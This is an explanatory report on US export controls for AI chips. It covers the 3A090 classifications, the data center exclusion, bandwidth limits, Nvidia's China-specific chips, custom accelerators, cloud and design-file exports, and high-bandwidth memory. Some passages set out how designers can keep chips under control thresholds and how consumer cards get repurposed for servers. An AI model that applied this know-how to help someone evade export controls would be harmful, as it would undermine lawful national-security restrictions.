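In April 2024, BIS split the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) license exception in two. NAC still applied to sales to China and other destinations for which BIS requires notice, while the new Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) exception covered sales that don't require it. The AI Diffusion Rule then revised both exceptions, according to JD Supra (2025).

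The current status of NAC and ACA is less certain. Morrison Foerster writes that the November 2026 rule removed "a number of license exceptions". NAC and ACA are older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding it should undo the 2025 revisions and leave the exceptions in place. This is an inference from their history, so a seller should check the current text of section 740.8 before relying on either.

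The same rule requires a license for advanced computing items, including the RTX 5090 gaming card, going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. In its 2023 form, License Exception NAC covered destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include none of the five countries. Unless BIS extended the exceptions, a supplier may need a license to ship an RTX 5090 to a shop in São Paulo.

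Chips that are below the 3A090 limits, or exempt from them because of the exclusion, usually fall under 3A991.p, a much less restrictive entry that starts at 8 trillion operations per second. In 2023 BIS also made these chips, which it called "low-level items", eligible for an older exception, Consumer Communications Devices, which allows sales of ordinary electronics to a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Cuba. The exception doesn't apply to anything in 3A090.

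### Is marketing a workable test?

A chip loses the exclusion if its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. Nvidia couldn't qualify the L4 for the exclusion by repackaging it as a gaming card, because it designed the L4 for data centers. A card's hardware and certifications can show what it was designed for. Server cards tend to rely on the server's fans for cooling and often have no display outputs, and their makers certify them for particular servers.

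But these are features of cards, and the note is about integrated circuits. The L4 and the RTX 4070 use the same die design, and Nvidia markets the L4 for data centers. On a strict reading, that would bring the RTX 4070 into 3A090 as well. BIS can't have meant this, since chip designers often use one die in several products and the exclusion would then exempt very few gaming cards. Sellers have treated the finished products separately, and Nvidia has sold the RTX 4070 in China without reducing its performance.

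The note also does not specify whose marketing matters. If a distributor advertises gaming cards as cheap AI servers, it is unclear whether the chips become data center chips, and for whom. The manufacturer may not know about the advertisement.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered industry comments on the 2022 rule. That rule had no data center exclusion, but some of the comments are relevant to one. One commenter asked BIS to replace the phrase "specially designed" in the new entries with technical limits. BIS replied that it needed the phrase to define what it intended to control. The same disagreement applies to the data center exclusion. A technical limit is easier to apply, but no TPP or performance density figure separates an L4 from an RTX 4070.

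Another commenter warned that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it restricted sales of consumer technology worldwide. BIS answered that it would regularly review the controls, including numerical limits that might need to change. It also asked the public how to refine the exclusion to spare more chips that raise no concern about training large AI systems. Such adjustments matter most for the ceiling of 4800, because gaming cards get faster with each generation. In 2023 only Nvidia's top gaming card exceeded it, but a fixed ceiling will eventually catch cheaper ones.

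The more serious problem is that the test depends on the maker's intention, not on what the buyer does. Nvidia's license for its gaming drivers has forbidden most data center use since 2017, which helps show that the cards are meant for something else but doesn't stop anyone from putting them in a server. In late 2023 the technology press reported that workshops in China were taking RTX 4090s apart and moving the chips to new boards with coolers that fit in servers. The same could be done with the 4090 D.

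The November 2026 rule seems to leave this gap open. Morrison Foerster describes its data center control as covering items classified in 3A090 and 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs. About 2,550 RTX 4090 Ds would reach the threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, but the exclusion keeps them out of those entries, so they don't appear to count toward the threshold.

BIS can tolerate the marketing test mainly because the ceiling limits how powerful a chip that wrongly benefits from it can be. A 4090 D has less than a third of an H100's TPP and 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. It also lacks the fast direct links that Nvidia's server chips use to exchange data. It is useful for running small and medium-sized models but poorly suited to training very large ones.

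BIS trusts the test less when it doesn't know the designer. As part of the presumption they must apply to certain advanced chips, foundries and packagers have to assume that the designer made or marketed the chips for data centers until someone shows otherwise.

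## Interconnect bandwidth: a test adopted, dropped and partly brought back

Under the original 3A090, BIS controlled a chip only if its processing score was 4800 or more and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS dropped the bandwidth condition in October 2023. Bandwidth limits returned in a different form in April 2025, apparently through private letters to chipmakers.

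According to Fortune (2023), the original controls targeted chips with fast links because such chips are well suited to being networked in data centers and supercomputers. The link condition also excluded gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores over 4800, but its only connection to other chips is the motherboard slot, which carries 64 GB/s. It came under control once BIS removed the condition.

### How BIS counted the 600 GB/s

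The Bureau of Industry and Security set its limit on the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, which is the sum of every link's bandwidth in both directions. The A100 has 12 links to other graphics processors, each carrying 25 GB/s each way, for a total of 12 × 25 × 2 = 600 GB/s, exactly the limit. Read literally, the rule also included the A100's connection to the server's central processor, which adds another 64 GB/s.

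BIS didn't count traffic to "volatile memories", which lose their contents without power and include HBM. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of HBM reads it at about 2,000 GB/s, so if BIS had counted that traffic, many chips with fast memory and slow links would have met the condition.

The limit applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the rate, so a maker couldn't comply by using a software setting that a buyer might undo. As with processing speed, BIS assumed the highest rate claimed in a manual or brochure.

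### The A800 and H800

Nvidia avoided the control with the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 GB/s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* described the other main specifications as the same or virtually unchanged. The A800's TPP is therefore still 4,992. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to The Express Tribune.

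The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Nvidia wouldn't disclose exactly how it differed from the H100, whose links run at 900 GB/s. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model on H800s, later gave the H800's link speed as 400 GB/s. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* had put it at around 300 GB/s, based on a Reuters report that Nvidia had halved the speed, but half would be 450 GB/s. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,832.

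It is harder to say what the slower links cost in training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China* called the performance hit "significant" but gave no measurement, and direct comparisons are scarce. A rough estimate is possible, though. Suppose a developer trains a model with layers as wide as GPT-3's (12,288 numbers) and splits each layer across the eight chips in a server. For each token, each chip then does about 1.36 billion operations per layer and sends about 172,000 bytes to the others. If the chips run at half their peak 16-bit rate and stop calculating while they exchange data, the times are:

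| Chip | Arithmetic (microseconds) | Data exchange (microseconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| A800 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| H100 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| H800 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The A800 takes about 3 percent longer than the A100, and the H800 about 15 percent longer than the H100. The H800 loses more because it does arithmetic three times faster than the A800, so exchanging data takes up a larger share of its time. Software can reduce the loss by calculating and exchanging data at the same time. DeepSeek did this, but had to reserve 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks for moving data.

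These figures cover only traffic within a server. Data going to other servers passes through network cards, which are much slower than either version's direct links, so the cut made little difference to that traffic. By this estimate, the chip Nvidia could sell to China without a license trained models about two and a half times as fast as the A100, which did need one.

### Why BIS dropped the test

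In its October 2023 press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the removal of the interconnect bandwidth test to public comments, recent technology and its analysis of how the first rule had worked. It presented performance density as a way to "preempt future workarounds". The law firm Baker McKenzie also read both the removal and the addition of performance density as a response to workarounds. Without the bandwidth test, the A800 and H800 fell into the upper tier on their total processing performance (TPP) alone.

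BIS could have kept the condition and lowered the limit, but Nvidia could have cut link bandwidth again, and the estimate above suggests that moderate cuts do little harm. BIS could also have controlled any chip that exceeded either limit. That would have closed the gap, but it would have put chips that have fast links but do no arithmetic into an entry meant for processors. The press release discusses neither option.

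### The H20

For its next Chinese product, Nvidia cut the arithmetic and kept the links. The H20 does 296 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits on a die of 814 square millimeters:

- TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368
- Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

At this TPP, the lower tier starts at a density of 3.2, so the H20 fell outside 3A090. It has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but the same link speed and faster memory.

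| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | listed | listed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | not listed | listed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | listed | listed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | not listed | listed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | not listed | not listed |

*Figures are for the server (SXM) versions, with 80 gigabytes of memory for the A100 and A800.*

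Restoring the 2022 test would not have covered the H20 either. The chip's links are 50 percent faster than the old limit, but its processing performance is well below the 4800 threshold.

### The April 2025 letters

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and other D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered there. Nvidia (2025) wrote in its securities filing that the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14, it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

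AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a similar requirement for its MI308 products, with charges of up to about $800 million, but gives no technical criteria.

BIS had not amended 3A090. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), concluded that BIS had apparently used "is informed" letters. In such a letter, BIS privately tells a company that certain sales carry an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs a license for them. A letter is quick to issue but binds only its recipient, so a competitor without one could in principle have sold a similar chip without a license.

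The only numerical limits come from Intel. It emailed them to Chinese customers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA and AMD Followed by Intel... US Expands Export Controls on China*. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which relays a Financial Times report, says a chip would need a license if it had any of the following:

- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
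- input-output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a combined total of 1,700 GB/s or more

The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times Intel's memory limit, which also puts it far over the combined limit. Its links are under the link limit, even counting its 128 GB/s connection to the central processor. This doesn't quite fit Nvidia's wording, which would cover a chip for matching the H20's link speed even though that speed is under Intel's limit. The memory terms differ too, since a chip with 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would exceed Intel's limit without matching the H20. Either the companies received different terms or Nvidia paraphrased its letter loosely.

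Nvidia's later products suggest that the 1,400 GB/s figure is about right. The RTX 5090 D, its gaming card for China, has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. In August 2025 Nvidia introduced a second version with 1,344 GB/s.

It is also unclear whether the requirement could apply to a chip that only moves data. Taken literally, Nvidia's phrase "any other circuits" would include a large switch chip, because the phrase sets no minimum for arithmetic and such a chip moves several times as much data as an H20. But the requirement was aimed at the H20 and its equivalents. Nvidia has since said the government might impose controls on its networking products in future, which suggests the company reads the letter more narrowly. Outsiders can't settle the question because the letters aren't public, and how the published list treats switch chips is a separate matter.

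### What happened to the requirements

The license requirement stayed, but the government became more willing to grant licenses. In the summer of 2025 it signaled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025), and in August it began granting Nvidia licenses for certain customers. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue, though no regulation set out this payment. AMD was still waiting for a decision on the MI308 that month (Hsiao, 2025, *AMD says US export license review delays MI308 GPU shipments to China*).

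Memory bandwidth then appeared in the January 2026 rule, but only as a condition for case-by-case license review. In November 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and H200, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter.

### Should there be bandwidth limits?

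The case for them rests mainly on inference, which means running a trained model. With a single user, an H100 takes about 21 milliseconds per token to run the 70-billion-weight model, while an H20 takes only 17.5, despite its much lower arithmetic performance. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, also described the H20 as suitable for inference, though weaker at training than Nvidia's best chips.

The advantage shrinks when many users share each reading of the weights. By this simple calculation, the H100 is faster with more than about 44 users at once, and more than six times as fast with 300. But the chip must also read each user's earlier conversation from memory, and sharing doesn't reduce that work, so memory bandwidth still matters for long conversations even with many users.

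Inference also matters for building models. Developers now train reasoning models partly by having them generate many attempted answers, which is inference. A chip that is poor at conventional training can therefore still be useful to a developer. One group wrote, in a statement that Fidelity reproduces, that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

A separate reason to limit interconnect speed is that fast links make it much easier to combine many weaker chips. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked for a "rolling" threshold that would combine TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and move with China's chipmaking ability.

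The first objection is that additional limits are costly for chip designers, who have another figure to stay under and can be left with products they can't sell when the limits change. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20. Designing for the limits has also caused trouble in China, where antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products.

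Bandwidth limits also cover more kinds of chips. Gaming cards need fast memory to draw images, and the RTX 5090 D exceeded the reported memory limit even though its arithmetic performance was low enough to keep it out of 3A090. A limit on link bandwidth with no minimum arithmetic performance would cover ordinary networking equipment. BIS could avoid this by adding a modest TPP requirement, but that would make the rule more complicated.

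Developers can also work around a limit on memory bandwidth. Three of the slower 5090 D cards can together read memory as fast as one H20. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data to read, and a chip designed to keep the weights in memory on the processor die needs little DRAM bandwidth. But the three cards have to exchange data through motherboard slots, at a small fraction of the H20's link speed, and on-die memory is so small that a large model needs many chips with good links between them. Limits on memory and links therefore work better together than separately.

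The A800 and H800 escaped the controls because BIS covered only chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast links, so Nvidia could reduce link speed and keep all the arithmetic performance. Opponents can cite these chips as evidence that bandwidth limits are easy to evade, but the limits Intel described cover any chip that exceeds even one of them, so a maker would also have to reduce memory bandwidth. The H20's advantage in inference depends on memory bandwidth. With just under 1,400 GB/s, it would need about 50 milliseconds per token for the 70-billion-weight model instead of 17.5.

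## Custom accelerators from cloud companies and start-ups

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators mainly for their own data centers, and several start-ups sell chips built for a narrower range of work than Nvidia's. 3A090 exempts neither group. In the text the Bureau of Industry and Security printed in February 2025, coverage does not depend on who designed a chip or whether it is for sale.

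Note 3 of the entry lists both TPUs and application-specific integrated circuits as examples, and the latter category covers the custom chips of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The next note mentions chips "excluded from ECCN 3A090 under Note 2 or 3", but Note 3 excludes nothing. This is probably a drafting error, and a company with an unusual design would be unwise to rely on that wording.

Extreme specialization doesn't help a chip avoid the controls either. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes the start-up Etched's Sohu chip, which has the data flow of one type of AI model built into its circuits, and proposes building in the model's neurons as well. Such a chip would multiply each input by a fixed weight. The TPP formula counts computations of the form A × B + C and doesn't require B to be adjustable, so these multiplications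 would presumably count.

### Scores from published specifications

TPP is calculated the same way as for Nvidia's chips, by multiplying the dense rate by the bit length in whichever format gives the highest result. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 4,614 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the TPU7x, which gives a TPP of 36,912, more than twice the H100's. The chip consists of two chiplets that software treats as separate devices, but each would have a TPP of 18,456 even on its own.

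Published figures for the same chip can differ without affecting its TPP. Google Cloud lists the older TPU v5p at 459 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits, while StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* lists 918 trillion at 8 bits. The TPP is 7,344 either way, because 459 × 16 and 918 × 8 are equal.

The TPP of TPU 8i, one of two chips that Google announced in April 2026, depends on which source is used. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give a rate of 10,100 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, for a TPP of 40,400. But heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) reports 11.6 exaflops at 8 bits for a group of 1,152 chips, or about 10,100 trillion operations per second per chip, which would double the TPP to roughly 80,600. Either the chip is no faster at 4 bits than at 8, or one of the figures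 is mislabeled.

Microsoft's Maia 100 uses unusual number formats. Microsoft gives its speed as 3,000 trillion operations per second at 6 bits, 1,500 trillion at 9 bits and 800 trillion at 16 bits. These speeds produce scores of 18,000, 13,500 and 12,800, and the 6-bit score counts because it is the highest.

The TPP of Amazon's chips depends on whether TF32 numbers count as 19 bits, their rounded length, or as 32, a choice that made no difference for the A100. Amazon lists its first Trainium at 190 trillion operations per second in both TF32 and ordinary 16-bit formats. Its TPP is 3,610 if TF32 counts as 19 bits and 6,080 if it counts as 32, which would put the chip in the upper tier. Counting TF32 as 32 bits would also give Trainium2 and Trainium3 scores of about 21,300 and 21,500, just above the limit of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of sales to China. The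 table uses 19 bits because that seems closer to the rule's wording, which refers to the inputs to the multiplication.

| Chip | Rate and bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v3 | 123 at 16 | 1,968 | under 700 | over 2.8 | 3A090.b or neither |
| Google TPU v4 | 275 at 16 | 4,400 | under 600 | over 7.3 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU v5e | 197 at 16 | 3,152 | 300–350 (estimate) | 9–10.5 (estimate) | 3A090.a (estimate) |
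| Google TPU v5p | 459 at 16 | 7,344 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 at 16 | 14,688 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU7x | 4,614 at 8 | 36,912 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU 8t | 12,600 at 4 | 50,400 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU 8i | 10,100 at 4 or 8 | 40,400 or 80,600 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Amazon Trainium | 190 at 19 | 3,610 | 840 (estimate) | 4.3 (estimate) | 3A090.b (estimate) |
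| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 at 19 | 12,673 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 at 8 | 20,136 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | 3,000 at 6 | 18,000 | 820 | 22 | 3A090.a |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | over 10,000 at 4 | over 40,000 | – | – | 3A090.a |
| Meta MTIA (2023) | 102.4 at 8 | 819 | 373 | 2.2 | neither |
| Meta MTIA (2024) | 354 at 8 | 2,832 | 421 | 6.7 | 3A090.a |
| Graphcore IPU MK2 | 250 at 16 | 4,000 | 832 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
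| Groq LPU (first generation) | 750 at 8 | 6,000 | 725 | 8.3 | 3A090.a |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 15,600 at 16 (estimate) | 250,000 (estimate) | 46,225 | 5.4 (estimate) | 3A090.a |

*Rates are dense, in trillions of operations per second. A dash marks an area that isn't needed, because the TPP alone decides the classification. The Trainium area assumes that its 55 billion transistors are as tightly packed as the A100's.*

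Meta built MTIA mainly to rank posts and advertisements. The 2024 version falls in the upper tier because its die is small, even though it has little more than half the A100's TPP and uses slow, cheap memory. Another 58 square millimeters of silicon would have put it in the lower tier.

### Chips that keep the model on the die

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units* notes that Groq and Cerebras load a model's weights into memory on the processor die. This memory, called SRAM, is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space for the same amount of data. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM and no other memory for weights, so a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits needs at least 305 chips to hold them.

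Like cache, SRAM lowers a chip's density, but that didn't help Groq, whose chip has a TPP of 6,000, over the main limit. Graphcore's IPU has a similar design, also without HBM, but performs less arithmetic. It has 900 mebibytes of memory on a die of 832 square millimeters, according to Google's paper *TPU v4* (2023). With a TPP of 4,000, it falls in the lower tier. Graphcore then raised the clock speed of the same design and sold it as Bow, which performs 350 trillion operations per second. This increased the TPP to 5,600 and moved the chip into the upper tier.

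The paper also gives an example of peak speed being a poor predictor of real speed across such different designs. In two standard training tests with 256 chips each, TPU v4 was 4.3 and 4.5 times as fast as Graphcore's Bow, although their TPPs in the table differ by only 10 percent and Bow's advertised peak is higher. Some of the gap may come from software, and the tests date from 2022.

Groq's chip has no DRAM, so it is within both numerical limits of the January 2026 license review policy for sales to China, even though its on-chip memory has a bandwidth of about 80,000 GB/s, about 24 times that of the H100's HBM.

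Cerebras avoids splitting a model among hundreds of small chips by making one enormous chip from most of a wafer. It advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. The dense rate is probably about an eighth of that, or 15,600 trillion operations per second, which would put the WSE-3's TPP at around 250,000, over 50 times the limit. The TPP formula adds up all the processing units on an integrated circuit, and the wafer is a single circuit. If Cerebras cut it into its 84 repeating sections, each would have a TPP of about 3,000 and a performance density of 5.4, which is in the lower tier.

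The choice between the dense and advertised rates matters more for the November 2026 data center control. About 48 WSE-3s reach 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at the estimated dense rate, but six would be enough at the advertised rate.

### Where the classification is uncertain

The exclusion from 3A090 requires that a chip be neither designed nor marketed for data centers. A cloud company's accelerator is designed for a data center, so the exclusion doesn't apply, even if the company never sells the chip and might argue that it isn't "marketed" for them. Google also rents TPUs to customers, which looks a lot like marketing.

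Chips built for internal use are harder to score because BIS assumes the highest speed the manufacturer claims, and these chips may have no public claim. The designer can still calculate the peak from the hardware. TPU v4, for example, has eight grids of 128 × 128 multipliers running at 1.05 billion cycles per second, which gives about 138 MacTOPS, or 275 trillion operations per second. Outsiders can't easily check such a calculation. The Next Platform's *With "Ironwood" TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025), written when Google announced the chip, relies on guesses for some of its characteristics but expects Google to publish more once it is available.

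An unpublished die area matters only if the chip's TPP is below 4800. Google gives only upper limits for the areas of some dies. The limit for TPU v4 is enough to classify it, because any area under 600 square millimeters puts the density above 7.3. The limit of 700 square millimeters for TPU v3 is not enough, because the chip is off the list if its die is larger than 615 square millimeters and in the lower tier if it is somewhat smaller. Google can classify the chip because it knows the true area, but a buyer of used hardware would have to ask or open the package and measure the die.

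Exporters have a reasonable basis for classifying reconfigurable chips by their advertised speed, because BIS presumes the manufacturer's highest claim. Intel's Stratix 10 NX, a field-programmable chip with built-in AI arithmetic blocks, is advertised at 143 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 1,144. That figure leaves out the multipliers a buyer could build from the chip's general-purpose logic, which the rule's phrase "maximum value theoretically possible" might seem to include. SambaNova, a start-up, calls its SN40L a reconfigurable dataflow unit. At 638 trillion 16-bit operations per second, its TPP is 10,208, which is already above the control threshold, so counting extra multipliers would not change its classification.

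The controls leave a gap for small chips sold in large numbers. Meta's 2023 MTIA has a TPP of 819, so 3A090 wouldn't restrict sales of similar chips in any quantity. About 14,650 of them would match the data center threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, but, like RTX 4090 Ds, they don't appear to count toward it. BIS separately restricts items for supercomputers in China, but it defines a supercomputer by its 64-bit or 32-bit performance, which many inference chips largely lack. The buyer's main obstacle is the cost of installing and connecting so many chips.

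### Designing a chip to stay under a threshold

Suppose a start-up plans a data-center inference chip that does 500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and reads its HBM at 4,000 GB/s. The die measures 600 square millimeters. The chip's TPP is 4,000 and its performance density is 6.7, which puts it in the upper tier.

The start-up can move its chip to the lower tier with no loss of speed by enlarging the die to more than 676 square millimeters, but the chip would still be on the list. To get off the list, it can either cut the chip's performance to 297 trillion operations and use a die of at least 743 square millimeters, or reduce the TPP below 1,600, where die area doesn't matter.

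The table estimates how much performance the two unlisted versions lose when running a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits. One user sends a 10,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. The last column shows roughly how many users can be served with each read of the weights before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

| Version | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer | Users |
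|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 500 trillion | 4,000 | 600 | 6.7 | 2.8 s | 17.5 s | 62 |
| Unlisted, 297 trillion | 2,376 | 760 | 3.1 | 4.7 s | 17.5 s | 37 |
| Unlisted, 199 trillion | 1,592 | 400 | 4.0 | 7.0 s | 17.5 s | 25 |

A single user of the middle version waits about 9 percent longer in total, even though the chip has 41 percent less arithmetic capacity. For training, or for a service with hundreds of simultaneous users, the loss in performance is close to the full 41 percent. The middle version also costs more to make, since a wafer holds about a quarter fewer of the larger dies. The extra silicon is useful if the designer fills it with SRAM.

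The start-up can also add faster memory, faster links or support for skipping zeros, none of which counts in the TPP formula. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched systematically for designs that comply with the rules. Their best designs were 27 percent faster than an existing restricted chip at writing answers but only 4 percent faster at processing prompts. This fits the estimate above, because memory speed limits how fast a chip writes answers, while arithmetic limits how fast it processes prompts.

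Reasoning models make this trade more attractive because they write long chains of intermediate steps. *RPU* (2026) reports that this work needs much more memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic, and therefore proposes a chip design that prioritizes bandwidth in allocating area and power.

Nvidia has used both ways of keeping a chip off the list. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) identifies the H20, L20 and L2 as the fastest data center processors Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules, and says they were designed mainly for export. The H20 and L20 rely on large dies, while the L2 has a TPP of only 1,544. Chips designed this way can still be restricted, as the H20 was by the April 2025 letter. A start-up that expects most of its customers to be in the United States or Europe would probably do better to build the original chip.

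### Shipping a chip to the company's own data center

The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long treated physically shipping or transferring hardware out of the United States as an export, even without a sale. Whether a cloud company needs a license to send its own chips abroad depends mostly on where they go. The table assumes that a US cloud company owns both the data center and the chip, which is in the upper tier and subject to the EAR.

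| Event | Type of transaction | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips go from Taiwan to Iowa | neither export nor reexport | no |
| Chips go from Iowa to Finland | export | no |
| Chips go from Taiwan to Singapore | reexport | no, if the company meets the reporting conditions |
| Chips go from Taiwan to Qatar | reexport | yes |
| Faulty chips go from Finland to Taiwan for repair | reexport | no |
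| The data center in Finland starts supplying a Chinese company with computing above the threshold | transfer (in-country) | yes |

Singapore and Qatar differ because of the exclusion for US-headquartered companies. Qatar is in Country Group D:4, where an older requirement applies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions no such exclusion for Qatar in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

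According to Wiley, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. The November 2026 data center control narrows that position. About 325 TPU7x chips reach its threshold. Google Cloud's common configurations include groups of 256 and 512 chips, so a Chinese company could rent the smaller group without triggering the requirement, but not the larger one. BIS excludes commercial recommender systems, the kind of work Meta designed MTIA for, from the control. The exclusion depends on what the Chinese customer does with the computing, so using a chip designed for recommendations isn't enough.

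### Sharing the design with a partner

Cloud companies rarely design a chip alone. They may hire a company such as Broadcom or Marvell to turn their architecture into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, which requires exchanging detailed technical files. For related technology, the 3A090 entry refers exporters to 3E001, which covers technology required to develop or produce listed chips. This would plausibly include the detailed circuit description and the final layout file. It doesn't include published information, such as Google's articles about its TPUs, or a manual that only explains how to program the chip.

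Sharing these files within the United States is not an export if everyone who receives them is a US citizen or permanent resident. Showing them to anyone else there can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS's earlier chip rules did not require a license for deemed exports, but a company should confirm that this exclusion still applies.

Emailing the files abroad or letting a foreign engineer read them on a US server is an export of technology. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, has joined Broadcom as a design partner for Google's eighth-generation TPUs. BIS doesn't require a license for Taiwan, so Google can generally send MediaTek the files there without one. If MediaTek forwarded them to its engineers in Singapore, the new license requirement for that country would apply, since Morrison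 Foerster says the requirement includes related technology. MediaTek couldn't use the exclusion for US-headquartered companies, though Broadcom's Singapore office might qualify.

Marvell has design centers in Vietnam, which BIS has long placed in Country Group D:1. Sending those centers files for a listed chip would also fall under the license requirement. Marvell might be able to use License Exception ACM, for advanced chip manufacturing, which the November 2026 rule kept. BIS narrowed that exception in January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, so both the recipient and the work would have to fit its terms.

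Since 3E001 depends on the planned chip's performance, a company has to estimate the chip's TPP and density before it shares detailed files. The start-up's 297-trillion design would avoid both this license requirement and the one for the finished chip. If the start-up later returned to 500 trillion operations, it would need to check every foreign partner again before sending the revised design.

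## High-bandwidth memory and chips packaged with it

In December 2024, BIS added paragraph 3A090.c, which controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. Before then, a Chinese company needed a license to buy an H100, but it could buy the kind of memory the H100 uses without a license and combine it with its own processor.

### How HBM works

HBM stores data in the same kind of cells as ordinary DRAM, the main memory of most computers, but it is faster because of how it connects to the processor. The maker grinds the memory dies thin, stacks them on a base die that handles communication, and runs thousands of vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, through the stack. A packager then places several stacks beside the processor on an interposer. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack with 12 memory dies of 24 gigabits each, for a total of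 36 gigabytes.

The wires between the stack and the processor are a few millimeters long, so designers can use a great many of them. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips, has 1,024 data lines. ALLPCB's *HBM3E Boosts Bandwidth for AI Training Workloads* (2025) gives a speed of 9.6 gigabits per second per line, so a stack delivers 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 1,229 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Each memory chip on an RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 lines and delivers 112 GB/s. The H200 gets its 4,800 GB/s from six stacks. Matching that with the gaming card's memory would require 43 chips, which would take up about ten times the area.

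In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that memory has to keep pace with processors, or "the full capabilities of the processor cannot be realized". It also said China's own advanced chips relied on imported HBM, which seems to be the main reason for the control. Earlier rules had made it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced processors manufactured, but any processors they did get made could still use memory from South Korea.

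### Memory bandwidth density

3A090.c covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density greater than 2 GB/s per square millimeter. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its footprint, so stacking more dies doesn't change the area. If the stack comes in its own package, the calculation uses the package's bandwidth and footprint instead. DRAM above the limit counts as HBM even if it doesn't follow the standards of JEDEC, the industry body that defines HBM.

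| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Footprint (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip (RTX 5090) | 112 | 168 | 0.7 |
| HBM, first generation | 128 | 40 | 3.2 |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 |
| HBM3E | 1,229 | 121 | 10.2 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 140 (estimate) | 15 (estimate) |

*Bandwidths are typical for each generation. Some products are faster or slower.*

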